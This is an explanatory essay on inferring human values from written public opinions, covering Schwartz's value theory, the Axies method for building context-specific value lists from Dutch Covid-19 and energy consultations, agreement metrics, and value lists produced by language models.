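# Using Values Found in Public Opinions to Guide and Explain AI Decisions

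## What a value list is and what an AI system could do with it

People who argue about a public question usually reveal some of what they care about, such as fairness or cost. Computer scientists have tried to gather these concerns from large collections of written opinions and turn them into lists that software can use. With such a list, a system might label new text, estimate what a particular person puts first, choose an action that suits that person and explain the choice. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the term "value inference" for identifying people's values and working out how they prioritise them, before the system takes any action. A group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands has done much of this work, largely with opinions that Dutch citizens gave in 2020 on Covid-19 restrictions and on local energy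 policy.

In *What Values should an Agent Align with*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) discuss a comment on Covid-19 measures from a Reddit thread about a protest in London. The commenter mentions freedom explicitly but only implies health. A system could label the comment with both values. Identifying freedom takes little more than matching words, but identifying health depends on knowing what the restrictions were for. The labels don't show which value the commenter would put first, since a person can speak up for freedom and still accept a lockdown. To find that out, the system needs more evidence, such as a choice the same person made between policies. It also needs someone to write a list of values that includes freedom and health.

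### Values that apply everywhere

In this field, a value is something a person treats as important and as a reason for acting. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) gives values six features. They are beliefs tied to feeling, and they refer to desirable goals. Unlike norms and attitudes, they hold across particular actions and situations. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Each person orders them by importance, and their relative importance guides action, because almost any action serves some values and works against others. This order is called the person's value preferences, or value ranking. Schwartz adds that people seldom think of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when two that they cherish conflict. Opinions on a contested policy are therefore a sensible place to look for people's values.

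General values are meant to apply in every situation. Schwartz's theory has ten, which he expects to find in all societies because they help people meet their biological needs, coordinate with others, or keep their groups alive. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same range into 19 narrower values.

| Value | What a person who holds it pursues | Narrower values in the list of 19 |
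|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
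| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite values tend to conflict. Defying an authority, for instance, serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement. In this theory, a person can hold opposed values and act on them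 at different times, but it is hard to serve both in a single act.

The borders between neighbouring values are somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and colleagues treat the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, which researchers can divide into more or fewer values. They tested a division into 19 values with 6,059 people in ten countries and found that the values could be told apart and that their order around the circle largely matched the theory. Finer divisions can be useful. In an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

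Health, the unstated value in the Reddit comment, does not fit well in Schwartz's circle of values. When Schwartz and colleagues re-examined older surveys, the items about staying healthy did not cluster with either kind of security. The researchers suggest that health may be a further value whose meaning varies considerably between cultures. Someone who had to label an opinion about infections using Schwartz's list would probably settle for security, which also covers public order and national defence.

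Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that studies in 82 countries found that individuals differ substantially in their value priorities, while most societal groups, on average, rank values in a similar order. An AI system can therefore infer rather little about a person's priorities from the group they belong to.

### Values for one subject, and the value list

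Liscio and colleagues define a context-specific value as one that applies to a particular context and is defined within it. On social media, for example, privacy means control over how others collect, process and spread information about oneself, while physical health is probably not a relevant value. A person's ranking of values can also change with the context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. For a decision on energy policy, one could ask citizens to choose between general values, such as security and self-direction, or between context-specific ones, such as landscape preservation and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues conjecture that the second question is easier for laypeople and more useful to decision-makers.

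Context-specific values depart from Schwartz's definition, which requires a value to hold across situations. When Liscio and colleagues had people draw up context-specific lists, they asked them to check each entry against Schwartz's other five features but not this one. A strict follower of Schwartz could object that "energy independence" is then closer to an attitude towards a policy than to a value. The label may not matter much for choosing a policy, but it matters more if someone wants to apply a person's ranking from one subject to another.

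A value list is a set of values that people identify in an opinion corpus, which is a collection of written opinions on one subject. Each value has a name, some keywords and a defining goal. For example, one value in a list for Covid-19 measures has the name "mental health", the keywords "loneliness, quality of life, stress" and the goal of protecting and improving one's emotional and psychological well-being. Liscio and colleagues produced their lists with Axies, a procedure in which small groups read opinions that a program selects for them. The corpus limits how broad a list can be, and they caution that values drawn from the opinions of Dutch residents may not be adequate for health-care workers.

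### Choices and reasons from the same person

Unlike the Reddit comment, the reasons people give in a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE) are tied to a specific decision. In this type of online consultation, citizens choose among policy options under limits and may explain their choices. In *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) report on a PVE they ran in the Netherlands in spring 2020, when the government was considering which lockdown measures to relax between 20 May and 20 July. Participants saw eight options, including allowing visitors into nursing homes and lifting all restrictions for people with immunity. For each option, they saw the projected effects on deaths, lasting injuries and household incomes, and the projected percentage increase in pressure on health care.

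Participants could recommend any combination of options, or none, as long as the added pressure stayed within 50%. A notice warned them that anything above 25% would overstretch the system. After submitting their advice, they wrote down their reasons, which researchers call motivations. They then named the options the government should not consider and explained why. 29,651 people took part and wrote more than 100,000 motivations.

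The choices alone allow some measurement. Mouter and colleagues varied the projected effects between participants. Some read that reopening "contact professions" (work done in close contact with clients, such as osteopathy or tattooing) would lead to 200 additional deaths among people over 70, while others read 1,000. A statistical model uses the way choices shifted with these numbers to estimate how much weight participants gave each effect. Participants as a group gave equal weight to preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 and 168 among people over 70.

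A figure like that covers only the effects that the designers thought to include, and it doesn't show why anyone cared about them. The motivations help explain why. Annotators counted the arguments of 600 respondents. In favour of nursing-home visits, 77 wrote that the danger of infection did not outweigh the danger of loneliness or of dying alone, and 17 wrote that deciding about family visits is a fundamental right. So the same recommendation could rest on a value like mental health or autonomy. Other motivations reveal hardly any value, such as those of the 41 respondents who supported contact between relatives because people were already breaking the rule.

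The method's limits carry over to any value list built on it. Participants decide alone, and Mouter and colleagues report the objection that people form preferences on unfamiliar questions by discussing them. The results also depend on how participants are recruited. The 3,358 people from a panel chosen to match the Dutch population in age and gender recommended options that would add 28% to the pressure on health care, on average, compared with 32% for the 26,293 who joined through open access. The Delft group took its Covid-19 corpus from this consultation and its energy corpus from a PVE in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân.

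### Three tasks, and the uses proposed for a list

Using people's values to guide an AI system involves three tasks. First, somebody must list the values that matter in the context. The system must then estimate how a given person ranks the values on that list. Finally, it must act on the ranking, for example by recommending the policy that best serves the value the person ranks highest. A few hundred varied opinions can be enough to make a good list, even without information about who ranks what, but estimating a ranking requires evidence about one individual, who may have written only two sentences.

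If a decision affects many people, the system first combines their individual rankings into one for the society. This is aggregation, the third step in the 2023 framework of Liscio and colleagues, after identification and estimation. The rule for combining rankings may favour the majority or protect the people furthest from the consensus. Liscio and colleagues illustrate the framework with a fictional citizen, Amber, whose estimated ranking is far from the aggregate. The list may lack a value she holds, or the system may have misread her behaviour. Amber may also dispute that she differs from society as the aggregate portrays it. The remedy depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the final ranking alone.

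In their 2022 paper, Liscio and colleagues suggested several uses for context-specific values. An agent could ask users about their priorities, such as whether mental health matters more to them than conformity, and a self-driving car could ask its passengers about safety and efficiency. An agent could also explain a decision by telling the user it had inferred that they cared more about fairness than regional benefits. They also mention turning values into design requirements, reasoning about conflicts between values, deriving rules for groups of agents, studying how values affect trust, and checking whether an AI system adheres to given values.

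Of these uses, they tested only value annotation, which means marking a piece of text with the values it expresses. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled opinions with either a context-specific list or Schwartz's ten values. They applied the context-specific values more often and agreed more with one another when they did. The workers also rated how clear the values were, and two policy experts rated how useful it would be to know citizens' preferences about each one. Those ratings make the other uses somewhat more plausible, since users need to understand the values named in a question or an explanation. But no participant in the study ranked their own values, and no agent made a decision or explained one.

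### How researchers score the results

Researchers score each task differently, mainly using four measures. For annotation, they usually use kappa, a measure of inter-rater agreement that corrects for chance. Suppose two people read 100 opinions and mark whether each expresses the value "health". Both say yes to 20 and no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10, so they agree on 80% overall. If each had said yes at random 30% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare values. If each person finds health in five opinions and they never pick the same one, they still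 agree on 90 out of 100, but kappa is slightly below zero. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

Rank correlation compares two orderings, such as a person's own ranking and a system's estimate of it. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. With five values, Spearman's version gives 0.9 if the estimate swaps only the first and second, and −0.6 if it swaps only the first and last. Kendall's version counts pairs of values. Swapping the first and second leaves nine of the ten pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, which gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

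Mean absolute error applies where values have scores, and is the average gap between the estimated and true scores. For example, if a person rates four values 5, 3, 4 and 2 on a six-point scale and the system estimates 4, 3, 5 and 4, the gaps are 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the error is 1.0. A system that guessed 3.5 for every value would also have an error of 1.0, but its guesses would not show which values this person puts first. A low error is therefore weak evidence of a good ranking unless someone has compared it with the error from a constant guess.

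F1 measures how well a model's labels match a reference set, usually labels from people. Suppose people marked 40 opinions as expressing the value "health", and a model marked 50, including 30 of those 40. The model's precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 30/50 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the reference labels that it found, is 30/40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 here, and it drops sharply when either is low. Averaging F1 over all the values on a list, with equal weight for each, keeps good results on common values from hiding poor results on rare ones. The reference labels are treated as correct, so where people disagree about which values a text expresses, a model can lose points for a reading that some of them would share.

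## Building a value list from a collection of opinions

Reading a whole corpus to list the values in it is rarely practical. The Dutch Covid-19 consultation, for example, left 59,461 usable opinions. Asking people directly which values matter in a lockdown doesn't work well either, because most people find it hard to think about values in the abstract. The Axies method gives annotators an easier task. A program chooses opinions for them to read one at a time, and they write down what value might lie behind each.

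### Choosing what to read

The program first converts every opinion into a vector of 768 numbers using Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It compares two vectors by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them and is 0 when they point the same way.

A value has a vector as well. The annotator gives the value a name and some keywords, and the program adds their vectors together and scales the result to length 1:

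M(v) = (M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)) / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

M(n) is the vector of the name, M(k₁) to M(kₘ) are the vectors of the keywords, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The name gets no extra weight, so a long set of keywords can outweigh it. For example, the value "safety" has 20 keywords on one list, so its name is one of 21 terms in the sum. The complete lists appear in Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024).

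The program picks the next opinion using farthest-first traversal. It scores each unread opinion by its distance from the nearest item already covered, which can be an opinion that anyone in the group has seen or a value that this annotator has written down. It then shows the opinion with the highest score and updates the remaining scores.

Suppose an annotator has read one opinion, about loneliness in nursing homes, and four remain. Their distances from it are 0.2 for an opinion about missing one's grandchildren, 0.5 for one about police checks, 0.6 for one about bankrupt shops and 0.7 for one about the national economy. The program shows the opinion about the economy, which is the farthest away, and the annotator adds the value "economic prosperity". The opinion about shops is only 0.3 away from this new value, so its score drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The opinion about police checks is still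 at least 0.5 from everything covered so far, so it comes next.

Because of this rule, annotators spend little time on repeated opinions. If ten thousand people wrote that they missed their grandchildren, one or two of those opinions would be enough. The resulting list therefore shows which concerns exist in the corpus but not how common they are. The rule also favours opinions that are unusual for uninteresting reasons, such as garbled wording.

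After each opinion, the annotator can add a value, change an existing one or do nothing. For a new value, the program suggests five similar words as keywords. It takes these from a separate set of word vectors that keeps opposites apart, since ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together. Annotators decide when to stop, but are advised to continue until several opinions in a row have changed nothing. A bar chart of their actions helps them see when that has happened. They can also call up the unread opinions closest to a value, which is useful if they have worded it badly.

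### Merging the individual lists

Annotators work alone up to this point, so a group of three produces three overlapping lists. If the lists contain 35 values in total, there are 595 pairs to compare. The program shows the most similar pair first, because similar values are the most likely to be duplicates and each merge leaves fewer pairs to compare.

The people who wrote the two values explain them to the others and can cite the opinions that prompted them. The group then merges the values, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged, in which case the pair doesn't come up again. When the group is satisfied with the list, it writes a defining goal for each value. It does this last to avoid defining values that don't end up on the list.

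### What two groups produced

Liscio and colleagues tried the method with two groups of three researchers who worked on topics related to values. The researchers were between 20 and 35 years old and lived in the Netherlands. Each group had two computer scientists and one member with a background in technology policy. Each group made one value list for Covid-19 measures and another for energy policy, for which the corpus held 3,221 opinions. Not all of the annotators were fluent in Dutch, so they read the opinions in machine-translated English.

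Each annotator spent about 70 minutes exploring a corpus, and each group then took between 105 and 120 minutes to merge its members' lists. Each finished list took about nine person-hours in total.

| List | Before merging | After merging | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 35 | 11 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
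| Covid-19, group 2 | 32 | 9 | Acceptance of misbehavior, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy, group 1 | 40 | 14 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
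| Energy, group 2 | 37 | 13 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

Individuals differed a lot in how finely they divided the subject. On energy, one member of group 2 listed 6 values and another 19. The discussion evened out these differences, and the two groups finished with lists of similar length.

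A few entries are hard to accept as values. "Acceptance of misbehavior" covers the argument, made in the consultation, that people are breaking the rules anyway. "Inevitability" is the realisation that one has to act regardless of one's preferences. Both passed the check against Schwartz's features of a value.

Some keywords are also overly literal translations from Dutch. "Mouth caps", from the Dutch word for face masks, is a keyword for "safety" on both Covid-19 lists. "Delivered to the gods", from a Dutch idiom for being at the mercy of events, is a keyword for "distrust". An English language model may well place that phrase closer to religion than to distrust, which would shift the value's vector toward religion.

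### Ratings of specificity, clarity and distinctness

The values in a subject-specific list should be more useful for decisions on that subject than on another. Liscio and colleagues asked two graduate students with a background in technology policy to imagine they were policy-makers and rate, from 1 to 5, how much it would help to know citizens' preferences about each value. The students rated 57 values (the 47 in the table and Schwartz's ten), once for Covid-19 and once for energy.

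The raters' agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.68, where 1 would mean identical ratings. After they discussed the two values on which they differed most and could revise their scores, agreement rose to 0.74. It increased from 0.69 to 0.76 for the Axies values but stayed at 0.51 for Schwartz's values.

Values scored higher for decisions about the subject they came from. Liscio and colleagues measured the gaps with Cliff's delta, which compares every value in one set with every value in another. It is the share of comparisons in which the value from the first set scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. For Covid-19 decisions, the Covid-19 values had a delta of 0.82 against the energy values and 0.66 against Schwartz's general values. For energy decisions, the energy values had a delta of 0.85 against the Covid-19 values and 0.92 against Schwartz's. Schwartz's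 values did better for Covid-19 than for energy, perhaps because the pandemic affected so much of life.

These differences are large, but the raters could often guess which list a value came from. They weren't told, but they saw its keywords, and a value with the keyword "mouth caps" or "solar panels" clearly doesn't come from Schwartz. Some of the gap may exist only because the raters recognised the subject.

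The same two people had already rated the 47 values for the first paper on the method, *Axies* (2021) by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues. The overall pattern was the same both times, but the scores of individual values changed. In the first study, "care" and "representation" scored below 3 for their own subject. In the second, "representation", "control", "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities" did, but "care" did not. Someone shortening a list by dropping its least useful values would have dropped different ones each time.

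Liscio and colleagues tested clarity and distinctness with 72 crowd workers. Each saw one list and rated from 1 to 5 how clear its values were and how easy it was to tell pairs of them apart.

| List | Mean clarity | Mean distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 4.47 | 3.71 |
| Covid-19, group 2 | 4.34 | 3.61 |
| Energy, group 1 | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| Energy, group 2 | 4.29 | 3.63 |
| Schwartz | 4.58 | 3.76 |

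Most values were clear to the workers. The exception was "distrust", which scored below 3, probably because its name doesn't convey its defining goal, that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems. The energy values were significantly less clear than both the Covid-19 values and Schwartz's. Schwartz has had decades to refine his wording, and in 2021 everyone was familiar with the pandemic, whereas few laypeople think much about energy independence.

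Telling values apart was harder. The mean rating was below 3 for 14.3% of the Covid-19 pairs, 22.5% of the energy pairs and 11.1% of Schwartz's pairs. Some overlap is normal on any list of values. Conformity and tradition, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, scored only 1.67, while self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides, scored 5. Liscio and colleagues point out that no pair received the lowest possible mean of 1, but only three workers rated each pair, so a single rating of 2 was enough to prevent that. The overlap matters for later steps because a person who can't tell two values apart can't meaningfully rank one above the other.

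### Whether two groups find the same values

If a list depends mainly on the opinions, a second group should arrive at roughly the same values as the first. To check this, Liscio and colleagues drew 100 random opinions from each corpus and had crowd workers label them with both groups' lists. Three workers labelled each opinion with each list, and a value counted if at least two of them chose it. The overlap between two values is their Jaccard similarity:

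J(v₁, v₂) = |O₁ ∩ O₂| / |O₁ ∪ O₂|

O₁ is the set of opinions that express the first value, and O₂ is the set of those that express the second. The formula divides the number of opinions in both sets by the number in at least one. If 12 opinions express "economic prosperity", 10 express "economic security", and 8 express both, J is 8/14, or about 0.57.

Every value had a similarity above zero to at least one value on the other group's list for the same subject. Liscio and colleagues took this as a sign that the lists are consistent, and in their abstract they include independence from the annotators among their findings.

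The threshold is too low for that. Suppose two unrelated values each fit 10 of the 100 opinions. They would share at least one opinion about two times out of three by chance, and sharing one makes J only 1/19, or 0.05. Since the other list has at least nine values, almost any value will overlap with something on it. Schwartz's list nearly passes the same test, although nobody derived it from these opinions. Workers labelled the same opinions with his ten values, giving 40 comparisons between a value and an Axies list. The value overlapped with something on the list in all but one comparison, where conformity overlapped with nothing on group 2's energy list.

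The size of the overlaps would be better evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Low similarity can mean that two groups understood the opinions differently, or just that the workers labelled them inconsistently. Liscio and colleagues ran no statistical test on this question and call for better experiments to check the result.

Reading the lists side by side is more informative. Both Covid-19 lists include autonomy, a value about money, one about health and one about having fun. In the energy lists, "planning for rainy days" and "technical reliability" are both about coping with unforeseen events. Group 2's "fairness" corresponds to two values on group 1's list, "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits".

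The lists also have real gaps. Group 2's energy list includes "free market economy", the belief that a self-regulating market brings the best results for everyone. The closest entry in group 1's list is "distrust", which expresses nearly the opposite view. An AI system using group 1's list could register that a resident is wary of big companies, but not that a resident wants to leave the energy transition to them. The two groups had nearly identical backgrounds, so less similar groups might well differ more.

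### How the lists relate to Schwartz's values

The same labels show which general values go with which context-specific ones. Self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several values on both energy lists, as did security and benevolence on group 1's Covid-19 list. This fits the idea that a context-specific list splits a general value into finer parts. Most overlaps were weak, though, and some general values matched almost nothing (achievement and conformity for Covid-19, stimulation and tradition for energy). Liscio and colleagues infer that a general value has clear counterparts only where it is relevant to the subject.

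That can't be the whole explanation for conformity. Group 2's Covid-19 list has a value also called conformity, whose defining goal is to comply with the authorities' rules, and that is part of what Schwartz means by the term. Yet the two values hardly overlapped. In Liscio's figures, the workers' agreement on conformity was slightly worse than chance with both lists. When people can't agree on which opinions express a value, its labels won't match those of any other value, even a near-synonym. The overlaps therefore can't be used to convert a ranking on one list into a ranking on the other.

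### Whether the AI parts help

Axies uses AI mainly to choose the opinions and order the pairs. No experiment has compared the method with a version that lacks these AI components. Liscio and colleagues proposed such a comparison in 2021 and again in 2022, but Liscio's 2024 thesis presents the same three experiments and adds none. A simple test would be to give some groups randomly chosen opinions and the same amount of time, then check whether their lists missed values or got lower ratings.

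The only evidence on this point is the annotators' feedback, which is mixed. *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) reports that annotators often looked at a suggested pair and changed nothing, and sometimes picked pairs by hand instead. The researchers suggest reducing the influence of keywords on a value's vector. This might help with values such as "control" and "safety" on group 1's Covid-19 list. "Control" is about following the rules and "safety" is about staying healthy, but both have keywords about masks and keeping one's distance. The program will therefore tend to treat them as similar, even though the group decided to keep them separate.

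### Lists made by language models

A language model alone could read every text, name the values in it and merge the names. The main example is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The study started from 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and described every value it found in one to four words. This produced 3,307 distinct AI values, which Claude expressed, and 2,483 distinct human values, which the users expressed.

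The researchers collected Claude's values and users' values differently. The model could infer values from Claude's behaviour, such as the way Claude redirected a request. To protect privacy, the researchers had it list only the values that users stated explicitly. Suppose a user is choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion, mentions the costs, and says that the reunion should strengthen family bonds. The model would record "family bonds" but would not infer that the user also cares about including poorer relatives. It found no human value in 54.9% of the conversations.

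Many of the human values it did find are about the task at hand. The most common, "authenticity", appeared in 3.8% of conversations, most often when people wanted help with marketing content, fiction or career materials. Efficiency and clarity came next. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user wants a shorter product title for an artificial pudding cake, and the model concludes that this user values clarity, conciseness and efficiency. That is reasonable under their broad definition of a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. But these preferences are too closely tied to one task to count as values in Schwartz's sense.

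The researchers organised only the AI values into groups. They converted the values into vectors and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into neighbourhoods. A smaller Claude model proposed names for broader values, removed duplicates, assigned each original value to a group and then renamed the groups to fit their contents. Repeating this gave further levels, each smaller than the one below by a factor of

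(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

where n_base is the number of original values, n_top the number of groups wanted at the top and L the number of levels. With 3,307 values, five top groups and four levels, the factor is about 0.115, which gives targets of roughly 380, 44 and 5 groups. The actual result was 266, 26 and 5, and people then reviewed every group and rewrote the poor names and descriptions. The top groups are practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. There are five of them because the researchers asked for five, whereas the Axies groups had no target number.

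Measuring similarity differently produces different groups. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used representations from a different model, Olmo, to sort the same 266 values into four groups. Two of these, careful task completion and avoiding harm to society, partly resemble groups in the original.

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the same algorithm to texts closer to an opinion corpus. They used 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice from men or women. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the one core value behind each of the two options in every dilemma. This produced 2,288 values, which the researchers reduced to 175, then 33 and finally 4. Assuming a single value per option simplifies the data, but it hides cases like the nursing-home visits in the Dutch consultation, which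 people supported for different reasons.

### What changes when a model names and merges

A model can read every text, so it doesn't need a rule for choosing a varied sample, but rare values may still be left off the list. Huang and colleagues, for example, removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations, again for privacy. By contrast, farthest-first traversal directs annotators to the opinions least like the others.

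Merging changes more. In Axies, the similarity of two vectors only determines which pair the group discusses next, whereas in the model-made lists it largely determines which values end up together. By then the model is working with short labels, and nobody who remembers the original text can object that two people meant different things by the same word. Huang and colleagues limit this loss of meaning by keeping the lowest level of their list, where "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" remain separate. A system that used only the five top groups would lose such distinctions.

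People still check the results, but they mostly approve a model's labels instead of writing their own. In Huang and colleagues' study at Anthropic, reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of cases for AI values and 93.8% for human values. In Chen and colleagues' study, two co-authors reviewed 800 of GPT-4o's labels and accepted 92%, with a kappa of 0.833 between the two reviewers. These figures are much higher than the crowd workers' agreement on the Axies lists, but accepting a plausible label is a very different and much easier task than independently choosing the same one. Huang and colleagues did not test agreement between their reviewers. They also warn that a Claude model may be biased towards finding helpfulness in Claude's answers, because its own training emphasised helpfulness.

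Chen and colleagues checked their grouping more strictly. Two authors each sorted 458 of the values into the four top groups and agreed on 423. The algorithm had put 96.7% of those 423, or about 89% of all 458, in the same group as the authors. So the values fit the four groups well, though the test can't show whether four other groups would fit equally well.

People can also revise a list of values that software has drafted. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), a model extracted values from explanations of moral judgements, and an algorithm clustered them. Five people then independently moved values between clusters, deleted incoherent clusters and merged those that overlapped. Four of the five proposed the same final list. This is a better sign of consistency than a Jaccard similarity above zero, but all five people started from the same clusters, whereas the Axies groups had no starting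 clusters.

A similar division of labour might work for the Dutch corpora. A model would draft the values from all 59,461 opinions, and a group of people would discuss and merge them. The raters and crowd workers who judged the Axies lists could judge the new list on the same scales, which would show whether the list is worse when people don't read the opinions first.

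## How people label text with values, and how far they agree

Once a value list exists, the next step is value annotation, in which people label text with values from the list. Researchers use the labels to estimate what a writer cares about, and to train and score language models that do the same. Both uses depend on people giving the same text roughly the same labels, but annotators often disagree.

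### The annotation task

Liscio and colleagues tested the Axies lists in a crowd experiment, where workers could label an opinion with one or more values or mark it as expressing none. Other researchers set a maximum number of labels, ask a separate yes-or-no question about each value, or have annotators highlight the passage that expresses a value.

These choices can affect the results. A worker who picks values from a list of 14 may overlook one they would have accepted if asked about it directly. A limit on the number of values forces people to choose among them, so two readers who see the same four values in a text can still submit different labels.

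Researchers then combine several people's labels. Liscio and colleagues used a majority vote to compare their lists, which is simple but discards information. A value that two of the three workers chose counts the same as one that all three chose, and a value that only one worker noticed is lost, even if that worker read the most carefully.

### One opinion with two lists

One participant in the Dutch Covid-19 consultation recommended allowing visitors into nursing homes and wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." Suppose three workers label this opinion with Schwartz's ten values, and three others label it with the second group's Covid-19 list. The labels below are invented, but plausible.

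| | Schwartz's list | Covid-19 list, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First worker | Benevolence | Mental health |
| Second worker | Security | Mental health, belonging to a group |
| Third worker | Security, universalism | Mental health, safety and health |
| Label after majority vote | Security | Mental health |

"Loneliness" is a keyword for "mental health" on the Covid-19 list, so all three workers find that value. Workers using Schwartz's list have to decide whether loneliness in nursing homes is about the welfare of people close to the writer (benevolence), the welfare of everyone (universalism) or safety (security). Security gets the most votes. But an argument for keeping visitors out because of the infections would probably get the same label, so the label would not distinguish the two sides of the debate.

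A context-specific list can also leave workers unsure which value to choose. The first group's Covid-19 list doesn't include mental health, and "well-being", "care" and "being social" all fit the opinion about loneliness. Three workers could easily each pick a different value, and the opinion would then get no label by majority vote.

Another participant supported lifting restrictions for immune people because "someone's got to keep the economy going". Both Covid-19 lists include a value that fits this reason. Schwartz's list puts wealth under power, which seems an odd description of the participant's motive, and security fits only loosely. A careful worker using his list might therefore mark the opinion as expressing no value.

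### The Axies crowd experiment

Of the 115 workers who completed the task, Liscio and colleagues kept the answers of 72. These workers had passed both attention checks in an earlier part of the session, where they rated how distinct the values were, and at least one of two checks during the labelling. The researchers allowed one failure in the labelling because the right answers there were partly a matter of judgement. They set these rules before analysing any answers.

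Each worker read a short introduction to values and to the policy question, then labelled 20 to 30 opinions using a single list. The session, including the ratings, took 32 minutes on average. With 100 opinions per corpus, three lists per opinion and three workers per list, the experiment produced 1,800 readings.

Workers applied the context-specific values significantly more often than Schwartz's. The difference in the number of labels per opinion was medium-sized for both Covid-19 (Cliff's delta 0.43) and energy (0.36).

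Agreement was also higher for the context-specific values than for Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, where "fair" agreement usually starts at about 0.2, "moderate" at 0.4 and "substantial" at 0.6. Average agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, and only two of them reached fair agreement. Many context-specific values reached fair agreement, and some reached substantial agreement. Cliff's delta for this difference was 0.43 for Covid-19 (p = 0.02) and 0.39 for energy (p = 0.03).

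"Fair" is a generous word for this level of agreement. Suppose all workers apply a value to the same share p of opinions. If one worker has applied it to a particular opinion, the chance that another worker does too is

p + κ(1 − p)

If workers apply a value to 10% of opinions and its kappa is 0.3, the chance that a second worker confirms the first worker's label is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%. With a kappa of 0.1 it would be 19%, and with 0.7 it would be 73%. So for a value in the fair band, a second worker would usually not confirm the first worker's label.

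### Whether the lists are ready for practical use

Liscio and colleagues conclude that context-specific values suit practical applications, because "the same laypeople" applied them more often and agreed on them more. But each worker used only one list, so the comparison is between different people. For each subject, ten workers used Schwartz's list, while 22 used the Covid-19 lists and 30 used the energy lists. Liscio and colleagues assigned the lists at random, which guards against systematic differences, but in a group of ten, two or three careless workers could noticeably lower the agreement.

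The length of the lists doesn't explain the gap. Workers applied the Covid-19 values more often than Schwartz's, although the lists are about the same length (11 and 9 values for Covid-19, 10 for Schwartz). The energy lists are longer, with 14 and 13 values, which may have produced some of the extra labels. But a longer list should make agreement harder, and agreement was higher.

Rare values are a bigger problem, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that three workers label each of 100 opinions, and a value gets only three labels in total. Fleiss' kappa is −0.01 if the three labels are on different opinions, 0.33 if two are on the same opinion, and 1 if all three are. Putting one label on a different opinion can therefore move a value from the poor band to the fair one. Workers used Schwartz's values less, so the agreement figures for those values are probably less reliable.

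The context-specific lists also had an advantage because the people who wrote them had read opinions from the same corpora. Workers could match words in an opinion to keywords such as "loneliness" or "bankruptcy". This is legitimate for labelling the rest of the same consultation, but the experiment didn't test how the lists would perform on a later consultation or in another country. A stricter comparison would also give Schwartz's values keywords about the subject, such as "infection" under security. If agreement then rose to the level of the Covid-19 lists, the wording would explain the gap better than the choice of values.

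The experiment gives a reason to prefer a list of values made for these consultations when labeling opinions from them. Whether the labels are good enough depends on their use. Someone counting how many of 59,461 opinions mention economic prosperity can tolerate a fair amount of random error, but not workers regularly overlooking that value. A system that must infer what one person cares about from two sentences can tolerate much less error.

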